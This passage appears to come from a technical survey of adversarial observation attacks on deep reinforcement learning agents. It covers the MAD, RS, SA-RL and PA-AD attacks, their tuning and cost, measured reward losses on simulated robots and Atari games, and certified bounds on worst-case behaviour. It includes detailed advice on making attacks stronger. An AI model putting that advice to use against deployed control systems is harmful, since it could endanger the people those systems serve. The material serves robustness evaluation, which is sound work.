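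The temperature reading raises the average to 44% of the maximum, but noise in the first step alone gives 59%. The later noise helps a little with the choice of side, since the search ends to the right of 0 in 52% of runs instead of 50%. But it lowers the average much more than this raises it, because every flipped sign wastes two steps, one in the wrong direction and one to make up for it, and the search has exactly as many steps as it needs to reach the edge.

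The plain steps fail on both readings. On the temperature reading, they are so short that the search is typically still within 0.002 of its starting point after ten steps. On the inverse-temperature reading, the noise pushes the search far outside the box at almost every step, and the projection returns it to one end or the other. With only two ends, picking one at random is a decent guess. In Hopper, the same search would return one of 2,048 corners at random, and the effects of the different coordinates would mostly cancel out.

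The example has a poor local maximum, which later noise is supposed to help with, but ten steps are too few for the noise to help. This doesn't show that noise is useless in general, because the example covers only one coordinate and one small budget. Noise might help more against a policy with many shallow bumps.

### Why the step size matters

The example also shows a weakness in the published step size. Ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ add up to exactly $\epsilon$, so a coordinate reaches its limit only if it moves in the same direction all ten times. For the same reason, the search can never leave the box, so the clipping in step 6 has no effect.

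The first step is in a random direction, which will be wrong for about half the coordinates. Even if the next nine steps are all in the right direction, those coordinates end at $0.8\epsilon$. With the DDPG setting of five steps, they end at $0.6\epsilon$. For a linear policy with a single torque and equal sensitivity to every coordinate, if half the coordinates start in the wrong direction, ten steps achieve 90% of the largest possible change in the torque and 81% of the largest MAD score. Five steps achieve 80% and 64%.

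Larger steps solve this problem as long as the attacker clips each coordinate to within $\epsilon$ of its true value. Clipping only to the range of readings a sensor can produce could let the search exceed the budget. In the two-peak example, doubling the step size on the temperature reading to 0.02 raises the chance of ending at the better peak from 29% to 53%, and the average score from 0.0086 to 0.0120, with the same number of gradients.

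In their attack CIVA, Wang and colleagues use eight steps of $\epsilon/4$, which add up to $2\epsilon$, enough to cross the box. That distance is also a sensible minimum for a MAD search. However, large sign steps cannot settle on a peak inside the box. If a peak is at 0.033 and the step is 0.02, the search keeps jumping over it. Reducing the step size over the last few steps helps, as does keeping the best point found.

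### What one attacked observation costs

A forward pass computes the network's output from an observation. A backward pass computes how that output changes with each coordinate of the observation, and takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass when the attacker doesn't need derivatives for the weights.

The attacker needs one forward pass at the true observation to get the agent's normal action distribution, which stays fixed throughout the search. Each step then takes one forward and one backward pass. Ten steps therefore take 11 forward and 10 backward passes, not counting the forward pass the agent uses to choose its action. The first gradient is always zero, so skipping it saves one forward and one backward pass and avoids the invalid number that an unsquared distance can produce there.

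An attacked agent does about 20 times as much network computation as an undisturbed one, but for the walking robots this is still very little. The PPO policies of Zhang and colleagues have two hidden layers of 64 units, so a forward pass for Hopper takes about 5,000 multiplications and a full search about 100,000. Simulating the robot's physics often takes longer than running such a small network, so ten SGLD steps do not make training ten times as slow.

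Agents that take images as input have larger networks, and an attacker working in real time may not be able to run many steps. CIVA searches along 32 directions instead of over 12,288 pixel values. Wang and colleagues report that this cut the time per frame roughly tenfold, not counting the time spent preparing the directions.

### Choosing the settings

The instructions published with Zhang, Chen and colleagues' 2021 code include an example command for MAD. It sets the type of attack and the budget but not the noise or the number of steps, so anyone who copies it uses the defaults for those two settings. The instructions also recommend switching off the randomness in the agent's actions during the test. The agent then always takes its mean action, which removes one source of variation between episodes.

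As with the plain Langevin update, noise tuned on an ordinary agent can be much larger than the gradients of a robust one, which are smaller. An attacker can check this by recording typical gradient sizes a short distance from the true observation and comparing them with $\sqrt{2/(\beta\eta)}$. The search is a random walk if the noise is far larger than the gradients, and noise after the first step serves no purpose if it is far smaller. Later noise is worth keeping only if the search beats the same search with noise only in the first step, using the same number of gradients.

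One way to check the number of steps is to double it on a sample of observations and see whether the KL divergence rises. When it stops rising, more steps will do little, but the search may still be on a poor peak, so new starting points are a better use of computation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits random starting points with improving the efficiency of FGSM-based attacks. In the two-peak example, four independent searches with steps of 0.02 find the better peak 95% of the time. A graphics processor can run them as one batch, so they need not take four times as long as a single search.

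Algorithm 3 returns the last point of the search, even if an earlier one scored higher. Keeping the best point instead requires one extra forward pass.

Power iteration finds candidates with less computation. Andam and colleagues added a version of it as an alternative to SGLD. It computes one gradient at a tiny random distance from the true observation, takes the gradient's sign and moves directly to that corner of the box. For Hopper, at most 112 corners can be best under the quadratic approximation, and each run lands on one of them. Ten runs take about as many gradients as one ten-step search.

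Andam and colleagues compared power iteration with SGLD while training an agent, and one round of power iteration estimated the largest KL divergence better than ten SGLD steps did. Part of the reason may be that power iteration always uses the full perturbation budget, while their printed SGLD formula takes plain steps of $\epsilon/10$ times the gradient and may not move far from its starting point. An attacker with time to compute more than one gradient could start a sign search from the best corner that power iteration finds.

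All of these choices are meant to raise the KL divergence, but a higher divergence does not guarantee a lower return. It is therefore worth running several complete settings through whole episodes and reporting the lowest average return. The settings also need to be tuned separately for each agent. Andam and colleagues tested 432 configurations of PA-AD, the attack with a trained adversary, against agents from six training methods, and found little overlap between the configurations that worked best against each. They did not test MAD, but its noise depends on the size of the gradient, which is a reason to expect the same problem.

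## How much reward the attack removes

A large change in an agent's actions may not reduce its reward, so the damage has to be measured over complete episodes. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2020 for robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They attacked each agent in five ways at a fixed perturbation budget and averaged the return over 50 episodes per attack. Researchers have since found stronger attacks, so these figures understate how badly the agents can fail.

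### The 2020 measurements

The table gives the average returns of agents trained with ordinary PPO. The random attack adds uniform noise within the budget. The PPO version of the critic attack, used here, searches for an observation with a low estimated value.

| Robot | Budget | No attack | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | RS+MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
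| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

MAD removed 52% of Hopper's return and 78% of Humanoid's, but only 3% of Walker2d's, which was no more than random noise removed. The Walker2d agent had a weakness that MAD failed to find, since RS removed 80% of its return at the same budget.

Returns on Walker2d also varied much more between episodes under attack. Their standard deviation was 38 without an attack and 716 under MAD. Two early falls in 50 episodes would produce roughly this spread and this drop in the average, so MAD may have greatly reduced the return in a few episodes and barely changed it in the rest.

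On Hopper, RS instead reduced the standard deviation from 542 without an attack to 33, so the robot probably fell at nearly the same moment every time.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The standard error of an average over 50 episodes is about a seventh of the standard deviation between episodes. This error is about 100 points for MAD on Walker2d and about 150 for the undisturbed Humanoid. Humanoid's return may be higher under random noise only because a few of its undisturbed episodes happened to end in a fall.

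Zhang and colleagues also attacked DDPG agents. Each was the median of 11 agents trained with the same settings, ranked by return under the strongest attack on each agent.

| Robot | Budget | No attack | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | RS+MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 | 1,473 | 187 | 180 | 336 | 142 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 | 3,086 | 2,504 | 2,745 | 606 | 2,056 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 |
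| Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 | −8.7 | −24.4 | −27.7 | −21.7 | −27.9 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 | 1,828 | 1,301 | 1,564 | 959 | 790 |

Against DDPG agents, MAD removed more reward than RS on Ant and on Reacher, a simulated arm. On Ant, the critic attack removed as much reward as MAD, because a DDPG agent includes a $Q$ network that the attacker can use.

MAD did not reduce the agent's reward on InvertedPendulum, where a cart balances a pole. The agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up, and it still earned all 1,000 under MAD, compared with 92 under RS. This may be because MAD scores an overcorrection as highly as an equally large push the wrong way, even though a controller can often recover from an overcorrection at the next step.

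The reward lost also depends on the training method. At the same nominal budget, MAD removed 52% of the PPO agent's return on Hopper but only 17% of the DDPG agent's.

The hybrid attack, RS+MAD, did surprisingly badly on two of these agents. It left the DDPG Hopper agent with 2,056 points, compared with 606 under RS, and did not reduce the pendulum agent's reward. RS+MAD is the same as RS when the weight on the action value is 1, so a full search over weights should never do much worse than RS alone. The weights that Zhang and colleagues tried were presumably not close enough to 1. Running RS and MAD separately as well would catch such cases.

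For comparison, the PGD attack on Atari agents, with a budget of one brightness step, cut an ordinary DQN agent's score from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

### From noise to a learned adversary

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested PPO agents on four robots and added two attacks. The first was *Snooping*, which Inkawhich and colleagues proposed in 2019 for attackers who cannot see the agent's weights. The attacker records what the agent does for 100 episodes, trains an imitator on the recordings, runs MAD on the imitator and shows the resulting observations to the real agent. The second attack used an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. The averages are again over 50 episodes.

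| Attack | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Ant (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Critic | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| Snooping | 2,234 | 2,786 | 1,637 | 3,668 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| RS | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| Learned adversary | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |

The attacks' effects vary most on Ant, relative to its undisturbed return. Random noise and the critic attack barely slow the robot. MAD removes 69% of its return, and RS almost stops the robot. The learned adversary makes it walk backwards, which earns a negative reward.

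In the instructions for their code, Zhang and colleagues tell users to expect about 1,500 points on Ant under the MAD attack, below 500 under RS with a single critic, and below 300 under RS after a search over several critics. They describe the random and critic attacks as unsuitable for evaluating PPO agents.

Across the four robots, MAD caused 47% to 69% of the largest reward loss from any attack, and RS caused 83% to 94%. A developer who tested only with MAD would have learned that all four agents were fragile, but not that two of them could be made to move backward.

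MAD reduced the Walker2d agent's return by 36%, whereas it had reduced the 2020 agent's by only 3% at the same budget. Random noise reduced the newer agent's return by 33% and the older one's by 3%, so the newer agent was more sensitive to errors of any kind, and its larger loss doesn't mean that MAD had improved. In neither test was the difference between MAD and random noise larger than the statistical uncertainty.

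Even results for a single agent can differ between papers. The Hopper agent appears to be the same in the 2020 and 2021 papers, since its undisturbed return and standard deviation match almost exactly. Under random noise, however, it scored 2,915 points in 2020 and 2,101 in 2021. That gap is far too large to be chance, so some detail of the test must have changed. It is therefore safest to compare attacks within a single table.

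MAD uses the agent's own gradients, while its black-box version, Snooping, uses those of an imitator. As one would expect, MAD was much stronger on Hopper and Ant. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, however, Snooping did at least as much damage. Either the MAD search falls well short of its maximum on these two robots, or changing their actions further removes little extra reward.

### How learned adversaries work

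Later papers call the learned adversary of 2021 *SA-RL*. It relies on the fact that, once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The attacker can therefore train a second neural network with a standard method, here PPO:

1. The adversary's network receives the true state $s$ and outputs a probability distribution, from which the attacker draws a perturbation $\Delta$.
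2. The attacker adds $\Delta$ to $s$ and clips each coordinate to the budget, which gives the perturbed observation $\hat{s}$.
3. The agent acts on $\hat{s}$. The environment moves from $s$ to a new state $s'$ and pays the agent a reward $r$.
4. The attacker records $s$, $\Delta$, $-r$ and $s'$. The adversary's reward is the agent's with its sign reversed.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the adversary's network, and the agent's network stays as it was.

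PPO trains the adversary to increase its total reward over time, so unlike MAD and RS, it can learn perturbations that are effective only in combination with later ones.

SA-RL needs no gradients from the agent. The attacker only has to run the agent, read the true state and see the rewards, so SA-RL also works on a controller that is not a neural network. MAD can't attack such a controller without an imitator.

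Training the adversary is difficult. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks in the attack's name because a trained network only approximates the best adversary. A badly chosen learning rate can produce an adversary that does little harm, making the agent look robust. They therefore trained about 100 to 200 adversaries against each agent and reported the lowest return. These adversaries differed in their learning rates, in how PPO limited its updates and in how strongly training encouraged them to vary their perturbations. The script they released for Ant runs 216 settings.

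Taking the lowest of many averages slightly exaggerates the damage. Even if all 216 adversaries were equally strong, the lowest of their 50-episode averages would fall about 170 points below their true average reward by chance, given how much reward varies between Ant episodes. The gap between RS and the learned adversary is much larger, at 1,140 points. Running the chosen adversary again on new episodes would remove the error.

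The unequal tuning is a bigger concern for MAD. The RS figure for each agent is the best of 30 trained critics, and the learned adversary's is the best of 100 or more. The 2021 paper describes no such search for MAD, whose results depend on the noise, the step size and the number of steps. Better settings might have narrowed the gap, although MAD would still choose each perturbation without accounting for its later effects.

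Sun and colleagues' PA-AD divides the work between learning and gradients. A network trained by reinforcement learning, the *director*, looks at the state and picks a direction in which to push the agent's action. A gradient search then looks for the perturbed observation that moves the action furthest in that direction. In a simplified form, with $d$ for the chosen direction and $\mu$ for the agent's mean action, the search solves

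$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \; d^\top\big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

This makes the learning problem much smaller. Ant has 111 observation coordinates but only eight torques, so the director chooses eight numbers instead of the 111 that an SA-RL adversary chooses. The reduction is far greater for an agent that receives images.

The gradient of this score at the true observation is $J^\top d$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $\mu$. This gradient is usually nonzero, so the search can start at the true observation without the Langevin noise or random start that MAD's search needs.

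However, the director has less freedom than an SA-RL adversary. In the driving example, where the car hits the obstacle only if it goes straight ahead, the simplified search always pushes the steering as far as it can. The director could choose hard right or the normal swerve to the left, but not the straight course between them, so it would have to combine pushes over several steps to cause a crash. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD also needs gradients from the agent.

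### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Andam and colleagues tested their agents against the RS, SA-RL and PA-AD attacks but not MAD. They compared eight robust training methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, which gave 24 agents. Each faced 2,328 attackers: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from RS. They ran each attack for 1,000 episodes, 20 times as many as in the earlier papers.

The learned adversaries did not win as consistently as they had in 2021. RS produced the lowest return for 13 of the 24 agents, SA-RL for eight and PA-AD for three. The margins were lopsided, though:

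| | RS strongest | SA-RL or PA-AD strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 13 | 11 |
| Lead of more than 100 points | 2 | 9 |
| Largest lead | 249 | 1,063 |

The left column lists leads over the stronger of the two learned adversaries, and the right column lists leads over RS. Most results would have changed only slightly without RS, but the evaluation would have missed some serious failures without the two learned adversaries.

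All 24 agents were trained to be robust, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary agents. In 2021, SA-RL was stronger than RS against ordinary agents on all four robots. Andam and colleagues also discarded agents that did poorly in a preliminary test against 40 RS attackers, which may have made RS look weaker than it would against unselected agents.

Testing one agent this thoroughly took 935 CPU-hours for PA-AD, 275 for SA-RL and 172 for RS, or about 43, 28 and 24 minutes per attacker. Testing all 24 agents took about 33,000 CPU-hours, which is nearly four years on a single processor core.

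In Wang and colleagues' 2026 tests of CIVA, MAD's results were as uneven as in 2020. MAD removed two thirds of the return on Pong but almost none on the simulated walker.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, DAPGD, an attack closely related to MAD, removed 23% of the return in the Goal task with 50 steps. A PGD attack that sampled single actions from the policy and tried to change them removed only 5% with the same number of steps. This supports comparing whole action distributions, as both DAPGD and MAD do.

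The paper also tested DAPGD on the Button task with the KL divergence in place of the Bhattacharyya distance. This version, which is close to MAD with a random start, did less damage at every number of steps tested. If the spread of the agent's actions is the same for every observation, the two scores are equivalent and the difference would be due to chance. The seven other attacks in the paper were all gradient attacks without a trained critic or adversary, so DAPGD's lead over them doesn't show how it compares with RS or SA-RL.

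Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) add to the case for planning attacks in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. (This Zhang is not the first author of the MAD paper.) They argue that attacks shouldn't aim to maximise the change in behaviour, because an agent can often take a different action and do just as well in the long run. Their example is a four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without touching hazards. It strayed a little but still arrived when they spread the perturbation over all its sensor readings. When they applied the same budget mainly to readings from in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

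Their attack, STAR, learns which readings to disturb and tries to steer the agent into a wide range of states where it is vulnerable. They report that it outperforms the leading earlier attacks. However, the robot example depends on the type of budget. If the budget limits the total length of the perturbation, disturbing the side sensors leaves less for the front ones. The box budget used for MAD limits each reading separately, so the front sensors can be disturbed just as much whether or not the side ones are.

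### Reporting a return under attack

No single attack gives the lowest return for every agent, so Zhang and colleagues judge an agent by its lowest return over all the attacks they ran. For the DDPG agents, the lowest return came from RS on Hopper and InvertedPendulum and from RS+MAD on the other three robots. MAD alone never gave the lowest return for any ordinarily trained agent in the three tables above, but combining it with RS lowered the DDPG Walker2d agent's return to 790, from 959 under RS alone.

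Two agents trained with the same method can differ greatly in robustness by chance, as the two Walker2d agents did under random noise. Zhang and colleagues advise training at least ten agents with the same settings and reporting the median one, because the best one would make the method look more robust than it typically is.

For the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method and robot. They attacked all of them with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and RS, ranked them by their lowest return and picked the median agent. They then trained learned adversaries against only that agent. This avoids training thousands of extra adversaries, but the median agent under the four simpler attacks might not be the median under SA-RL. Andam and colleagues instead report the agent that did best under attack in their search over training settings, so a developer who trains one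 agent should expect a lower return under attack than they report.

Averages can conceal rare failures. Andam and colleagues report the *interquartile mean*, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the returns and averages the rest. This makes it less sensitive to outliers than an ordinary average, but the outliers may be what matters in a safety test. If MAD did make the Walker2d robot fall in two episodes out of 50, the interquartile mean would show almost no loss. The share of episodes that end in a fall, or the average return in the worst tenth of episodes, would reveal the problem.

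Percentage losses can also mislead, so raw returns should appear alongside them. Reacher's return is negative even without an attack, so a percentage loss means little there. A Hopper robot that falls early still collects several hundred points, so a return of 636 is close to a complete failure even though it is 20% of normal.

A result at one budget is not enough to compare attacks, because every attack looks harmless when the budget is very small, and even a crude attack may do nearly all the damage possible when it is very large. Zhang and colleagues plot the returns of their PPO agents against the budget, using 50 episodes for each point. RS and RS+MAD are usually the strongest attacks in these plots, and MAD is competitive against the ordinary agents.

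A fixed budget also sets the same limit in every state. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can lose most of its information and still recover, but the same disturbance on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible. They propose attacks that adjust their strength to the state, so that the agent can still achieve a chosen fraction of the gap between the normal and the worst-case return. These attacks were designed for training, but the example also applies to testing, since an agent's return at a given budget may depend on a few critical moments.

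### Where MAD is still useful

MAD needs no trained critic, second policy or rewards, so an attacker can run it on recorded observations without the simulator. For Hopper, each search takes about 100,000 multiplications, so attacking every step in 50 episodes of 1,000 steps each takes about 5 billion. A single processor core can do that arithmetic in seconds, although the simulator and other software add to the time.

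MAD saves a lot of time compared with training hundreds of adversaries, but only a modest amount compared with a single RS attack. Zhang and colleagues say that training an RS critic usually takes a few minutes, so a developer who can run the environment has little reason to use only MAD.

MAD makes sense as an early check that a developer can run on every saved version of an agent during training, or on dozens of candidates before choosing which ones to put through a test that takes more compute. If the return collapses, the developer knows the agent has a real weakness without running a stronger attack. The developer learns very little when the return holds up, because a stronger attack may still succeed. The first Walker2d agent, for example, kept 97% of its return under MAD but only 20% under RS.

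## How close the attack comes to the true worst case

When an attack barely lowers an agent's return, either the agent is robust or the attacker missed a perturbation that would have lowered it more. The attacker can partly check which is true by calculating the most that any perturbation within the budget could change the agent's action.

### Bracketing the largest change

The largest KL divergence within the budget is at least as high as the one SGLD finds. The search therefore gives a lower bound, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the true maximum can be much higher, because the search may stop at a local one. A convex relaxation gives an upper bound. It replaces the network with a simpler description that covers every output the network can produce, and usually some that it can't. With $\hat{s}_{\text{SGLD}}$ for the perturbation found and $\overline{D}(s)$ for the upper bound, the true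 maximum lies between the two:

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_{\text{SGLD}})\big) \;\le\; \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big) \;\le\; \overline{D}(s)$$

If SGLD reaches 0.10 and the upper bound is 0.12, the search has found at least 83% of the largest possible change, and a better optimiser would gain little. If the upper bound is 30, the search may have failed or the bound may be loose. More searching can narrow the gap only by finding a larger change, and a tighter relaxation only by lowering the upper bound.

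An exact answer would be better than a bracket, but Everett and colleagues note that computing exact output bounds is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. No known algorithm is guaranteed to compute these bounds in polynomial time.

### Interval bounds and CROWN

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) sends a range of values through the network instead of a single observation:

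1. Each coordinate of the observation starts with the range from $s_i - \epsilon$ to $s_i + \epsilon$, which has centre $c_i = s_i$ and radius $r_i = \epsilon$.
2. At a layer that computes $Wx + b$, the new centres are $Wc + b$ and the new radii are $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. The activation function is applied to both ends of each range. This works for ReLU and tanh because neither ever decreases.
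4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 up to the output gives a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $u_i$ for each torque's mean.

For a Gaussian policy with fixed standard deviations $\sigma_i$, these ranges limit the KL divergence:

$$\overline{D}(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\max\big(u_i - \mu_i(s),\; \mu_i(s) - l_i\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

IBP takes only about twice as much computation as an ordinary forward pass, but it doesn't account for the units in a layer all depending on the same observation. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −0.1 and 0.1 and two hidden units, $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(1 + x)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(1 + x/2)$, and its torque is $h_1 - h_2$. IBP bounds $h_1$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $h_2$ between 0.95 and 1.05, which gives a torque between −0.15 and 0.15. The true torque is $x/2$, which stays between −0.05 and 0.05. IBP's range is wider because it combines the highest $h_1$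 with the lowest $h_2$, though no single $x$ produces both. The resulting bound on the KL divergence is nine times too high, and this kind of error usually grows from layer to layer.

CROWN, an earlier method by the MAD paper's first author and colleagues, avoids much of this error by keeping each unit as a function of the observation. In the example, it would subtract $1 + x/2$ from $1 + x$ and get the exact range. The difficulty lies in ReLU units whose input $z$ can be either negative or positive, say between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. Everett and colleagues use CROWN's predecessor, Fast-Lin, which encloses such a unit between two parallel lines:

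$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

For inputs between −1 and 3, the lower line is $0.75z$ and the upper line is $0.75(z+1)$. CROWN can choose a different slope for the lower line. Here it would use $z$, which cuts the area between the lower line and the ReLU curve to a third. CROWN also handles other activation functions, such as tanh.

The calculation then runs backwards from the output. To bound a torque from above, it replaces each unit with a positive weight by its upper line and each unit with a negative weight by its lower line, then does the same for the layer before. The result is a linear function of the observation, $w^\top \hat{s} + b$, whose maximum over the box is $w^\top s + b + \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. FGSM relies on the same maximization.

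### Bounds for trained agents

Zhang and colleagues computed upper bounds on the KL divergence for ordinary PPO agents and for agents they trained to be robust using convex relaxations. The last two columns show the equivalent shift in the mean action for each bound, in standard deviations.

| Robot | Robust agent | Ordinary agent | Shift, robust | Shift, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.1232 | 32.16 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
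| Walker2d | 0.0983 | 31.56 | 0.44 | 7.9 |
| Humanoid | 3.529 | 925,140 | 2.7 | 1,360 |

The bound for the ordinary Humanoid agent is useless because it would hold whether the true maximum were 5 or 500,000. Zhang and colleagues used CROWN for the ordinary agents and the looser IBP for the robust ones, so the choice of method does not explain why the robust agents have lower bounds. But training with relaxations also favours networks that are easy to bound, so the ratio of about 260 between the bounds for the two Hopper agents probably overstates the difference in their true sensitivity.

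The paper does not list the divergences that SGLD reached on these agents, so the lower end of each bracket is missing. For the robust Hopper agent, a developer could measure the missing value and learn something about how close the search comes to the worst case. For the ordinary Humanoid agent, no plausible SGLD result would come close to the upper bound.

For DDPG agents, the bounds apply to the distance between the disturbed and the normal action. Hopper's action consists of three torques, each between −1 and 1, so that distance cannot exceed 3.46. The bound was 2.61 for the ordinary agent and 0.05 for the robust one.

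### The optimiser's gap and the objective's gap

A MAD attack falls short of the true worst case in two ways. The *optimiser's gap* is the difference between the largest KL divergence within the budget and the one the search finds. The *objective's gap* is how much more return the strongest adversary could remove than a perfect MAD attacker, which always finds the largest change in action.

The bounds above limit only the optimiser's gap. The objective's gap can be large, as it was for the robust Hopper agent. MAD lowered that agent's return by 7%, from 3,704 to 3,443, while RS lowered it to 1,236. If the bound of 0.1232 also holds roughly during attacked episodes, RS removed two thirds of the return by shifting the action by at most half a standard deviation on average. When the agent samples its torques at random, the noise typically moves the action by about 1.7 standard deviations. That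 noise mostly averages out over many steps, whereas an attacker can keep pushing in a harmful direction.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A longer search, more restarts or a fine grid, scored by KL divergence | How large the optimiser's gap is at least |
| Upper bound from a convex relaxation | How large the optimiser's gap can be at most |
| A perfect MAD attacker against the strongest adversary, scored by return | The objective's gap |
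| MAD against RS or a learned adversary, scored by return | Both gaps together |

Most published comparisons are of the last kind. For example, RS defeated the ordinary DDPG agent on InvertedPendulum, while MAD did no damage. The agent's observation has only four coordinates, so an attacker could tell the gaps apart by trying 21 values of each, 194,481 points in all. If the best of these points changes the action much more than MAD's perturbation does, MAD's search has failed. If not, MAD has found roughly the largest change, and that change is harmless.

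The certificates don't explain why the pendulum agent fails. The upper bound on the change in its action is 0.992, compared with 0.787 for a robust agent that kept all 1,000 points under every attack. Zhang and colleagues computed the robust agent's bound with the looser method, so the largest change in its action may actually be much smaller than 0.787.

When observations have too many coordinates for a grid to be practical, a developer can score RS perturbations by KL divergence in the same states. Any RS perturbation with a higher divergence than MAD's proves that the MAD search missed the maximum. PA-AD also reached a higher divergence than MAD in the walker tests by Wang and colleagues, which suggests the same problem, but the comparison is not exact because the two attacks led the agent into different states.

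Conclusions based on MAD alone are therefore risky. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used only MAD to attack its simulated robots and concluded that HalfCheetah is "naturally robust" up to a budget of 0.075, because an ordinary agent still scored 5,179 out of 5,566. The paper did not test whether RS or a learned adversary would do more damage.

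Their own training method, RADIAL, looked strong in the same tests. A RADIAL agent on Hopper lost 13% of its return under MAD at a budget of 0.075. When Andam and colleagues trained a RADIAL agent and attacked it with RS at the same budget, it lost 75%. The agents are different, but the gap between the two losses is far larger than one would expect from differences in training alone.

### Exact evaluation in small problems

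For environments with few states, Zhang and colleagues give a procedure, Algorithm 1, that computes a fixed policy's value under the strongest adversary:

1. Set the value of every state to zero.
2. For each state, try every observation in $B(s)$. Compute the expected reward for the agent's response, plus the discounted value of the next state.
3. Keep the lowest result as the state's new value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values almost stop changing.

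Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. In the three-state toy environment, where values go up to 100 and $\gamma = 0.99$, 917 sweeps are enough to bring the error below 0.01.

This environment also allows an exact test of MAD's objective. The three states form a ring, and the agent can stay where it is or move to the next state. It earns a reward of 1 for moving on from the first state and for staying in the second or third. One example policy stays with probability 0.5 when it observes the first state, 0.9 for the second and 0.05 for the third. The adversary can report any of the three states, so MAD can find the exact maximum of its objective by comparing them, without a gradient search.

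| Attack | Value of the first state |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7 |
| Perfect MAD | 82.5 |
| Strongest adversary | 9.1 |

Perfect MAD helps this agent. In the first state, the largest change to the agent's action makes it move on 95% of the time, which is the right choice. In the third state, the agent nearly always acts wrongly, so the largest change makes it nearly always act correctly. The policy was chosen to produce this result, but a well-trained agent is usually right, so a large change to its action is more likely to do harm.

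Exact evaluation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. Even a coarse grid with ten values for each of Hopper's 11 coordinates has 100 billion states.

### Certified actions and Greedy Worst-Case Reward

Agents with discrete actions allow a stronger guarantee. If $a^*$ is a DQN agent's normal action, a convex relaxation can compute an upper bound on $Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(\hat{s}, a^*)$ for every other action $a$. If every bound is zero or less, no perturbation within the budget can change the agent's choice. The *action certification rate* is the share of an episode's actions that have this guarantee.

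One of Zhang and colleagues' robust agents had a certification rate of 100% on Pong. The attacker could not change any of its moves from the starting conditions tested, so its return was guaranteed as well. Below 100%, a guarantee on the return requires following every possible action at every uncertified step. With two possible actions at each step, ten uncertified steps require 1,024 episodes and 100 require about $10^{30}$.

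A low certification rate does not show that an agent is weak. Another of their agents, trained against PGD perturbations instead of relaxations, also kept a perfect score of 21 on Pong under a ten-step PGD attack, even though none of its actions could be certified.

Oikarinen and colleagues introduced *Greedy Worst-Case Reward* (GWC), which estimates the worst return from a single episode. At each step, it computes upper and lower bounds on the score that the network gives each action. An action counts as possible if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. The agent takes the possible action with the lowest score without perturbation.

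GWC is not a strict bound in either direction. It can be too pessimistic, because loose relaxations admit actions that no perturbation can trigger, or too optimistic, because the worst action now may not lead to the worst episode. Oikarinen and colleagues tested only the greedy choice of actions, by comparing GWC with an exhaustive search through all possible actions on the task of reaching the first reward in Freeway within 80 frames. The two agreed perfectly at three budgets, and in 37 of 40 episodes at two others.

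The table gives some of their results at a budget of 1/255. SA-DQN is Zhang and colleagues' robust version of DQN.

| Game and agent | No attack | PGD | GWC | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, ordinary DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | 0% |
| Pong, ordinary A3C | 21 | 21 | −21 | 0% |
| BankHeist, ordinary A3C | 1,109 | 1,103 | 0.5 | 0% |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99.4% |

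PGD and GWC agree for the ordinary DQN agent on Pong and the RADIAL agent on RoadRunner, which makes both results more credible. In the other three rows, PGD finds no serious weakness but GWC does not rule out total failure, so the agent's robustness is almost completely unknown.

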